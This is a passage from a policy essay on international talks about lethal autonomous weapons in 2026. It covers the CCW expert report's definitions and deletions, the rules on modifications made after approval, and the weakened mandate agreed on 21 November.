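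A smaller gap in responsibility would remain. The man might have scored 0.62 because of a quirk in the model's weights that no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps no individual would then be at fault. But the officials who approved the weapon knew such quirks were possible and accepted the risk on other people's behalf, so they owe an explanation of why it was worth taking.

### The expert text of September 2026

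Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone that can fire on its own would therefore fit the description even if its crew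 normally approved each shot, while one that can't fire until an operator clicks to approve presumably would not, even if the operator gave the decision little thought.

The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have selected and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction. EJIL: Talk! points out that a difficulty remains with networks in which one sensor finds a target, a second confirms it and a distant launcher fires, because it may be impossible to determine in advance which of these components belong to the weapon.

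According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version drops references to ethical considerations and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Yu relays a Washington Post account, based on anonymous sources, that the two countries also led the removal of a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets.

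These deletions make the American case against "human control" harder to accept. If the term is too vague, it should be defined more precisely, and the definition could include human review and predictability.

### Changes after approval

In an earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group asked states to review any modification to an already approved weapon that significantly affected how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects they expected it to have. It also asked them to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly alter its own mission parameters, for example by learning during an operation, without human intervention.

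Provisions on legal reviews and mission parameters were still in the text on the last day. Hours before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read the paragraph on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person had already authorised. So the group seems to have kept at least part of this protection. But the report creates no binding duty, and each state would review its own changes.

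The draft's test for modifications is good because it looks at effects. Lowering a threshold can multiply the number of civilians flagged, so it would surely need a review, even though it changes a single number and an engineer might reasonably call it trivial. But the test, like the Pentagon's rule on "substantial" changes, leaves somebody to decide what counts as significant. The limit on changing mission parameters wouldn't help in the captain's case, because it applies to changes that the weapon makes to itself, and her involvement already meets its requirement for human intervention.

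### The outcome of 21 November

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Accounts of their timetable differ. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, reports that they wanted to finish within a year. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes a proposal with a 2028 deadline, backed by most states, and a one-year version, backed by about a dozen.

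Austria had argued for a treaty at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its diplomat said that humans must always remain in control, that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a clear goal would settle nothing. The legal news service Jurist reported that supporters of a treaty also argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

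Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

Existing law applies, as Russia says and nearly everyone at the talks agreed. But it doesn't set how long before a death a person may make the last judgement, or what confidence level a machine must reach in identifying someone as a fighter. If each state answers these questions for itself, an army that wants a low threshold can easily find a reading of the law that allows it.

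Løvold describes how the treaty proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of his account comes from delegates, but other reports agree about the result.

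ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to have the expert group draft a possible accord by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted, and any of them will still be able to refuse. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

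In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) recommended much more specific rules, which would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature. These rules would protect the man on the road whatever he was carrying. They would also rule out setting a drone to attack a petrol station, as in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station is not military by nature even when an army uses it.

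Such a ban would be hard to verify, because an army could show inspectors a drone set to attack tanks and change the target profile to people the next day. But soldiers would still have a clear rule to follow, and prosecutors would know what they had to prove.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this in 1997 with the ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither country has joined.
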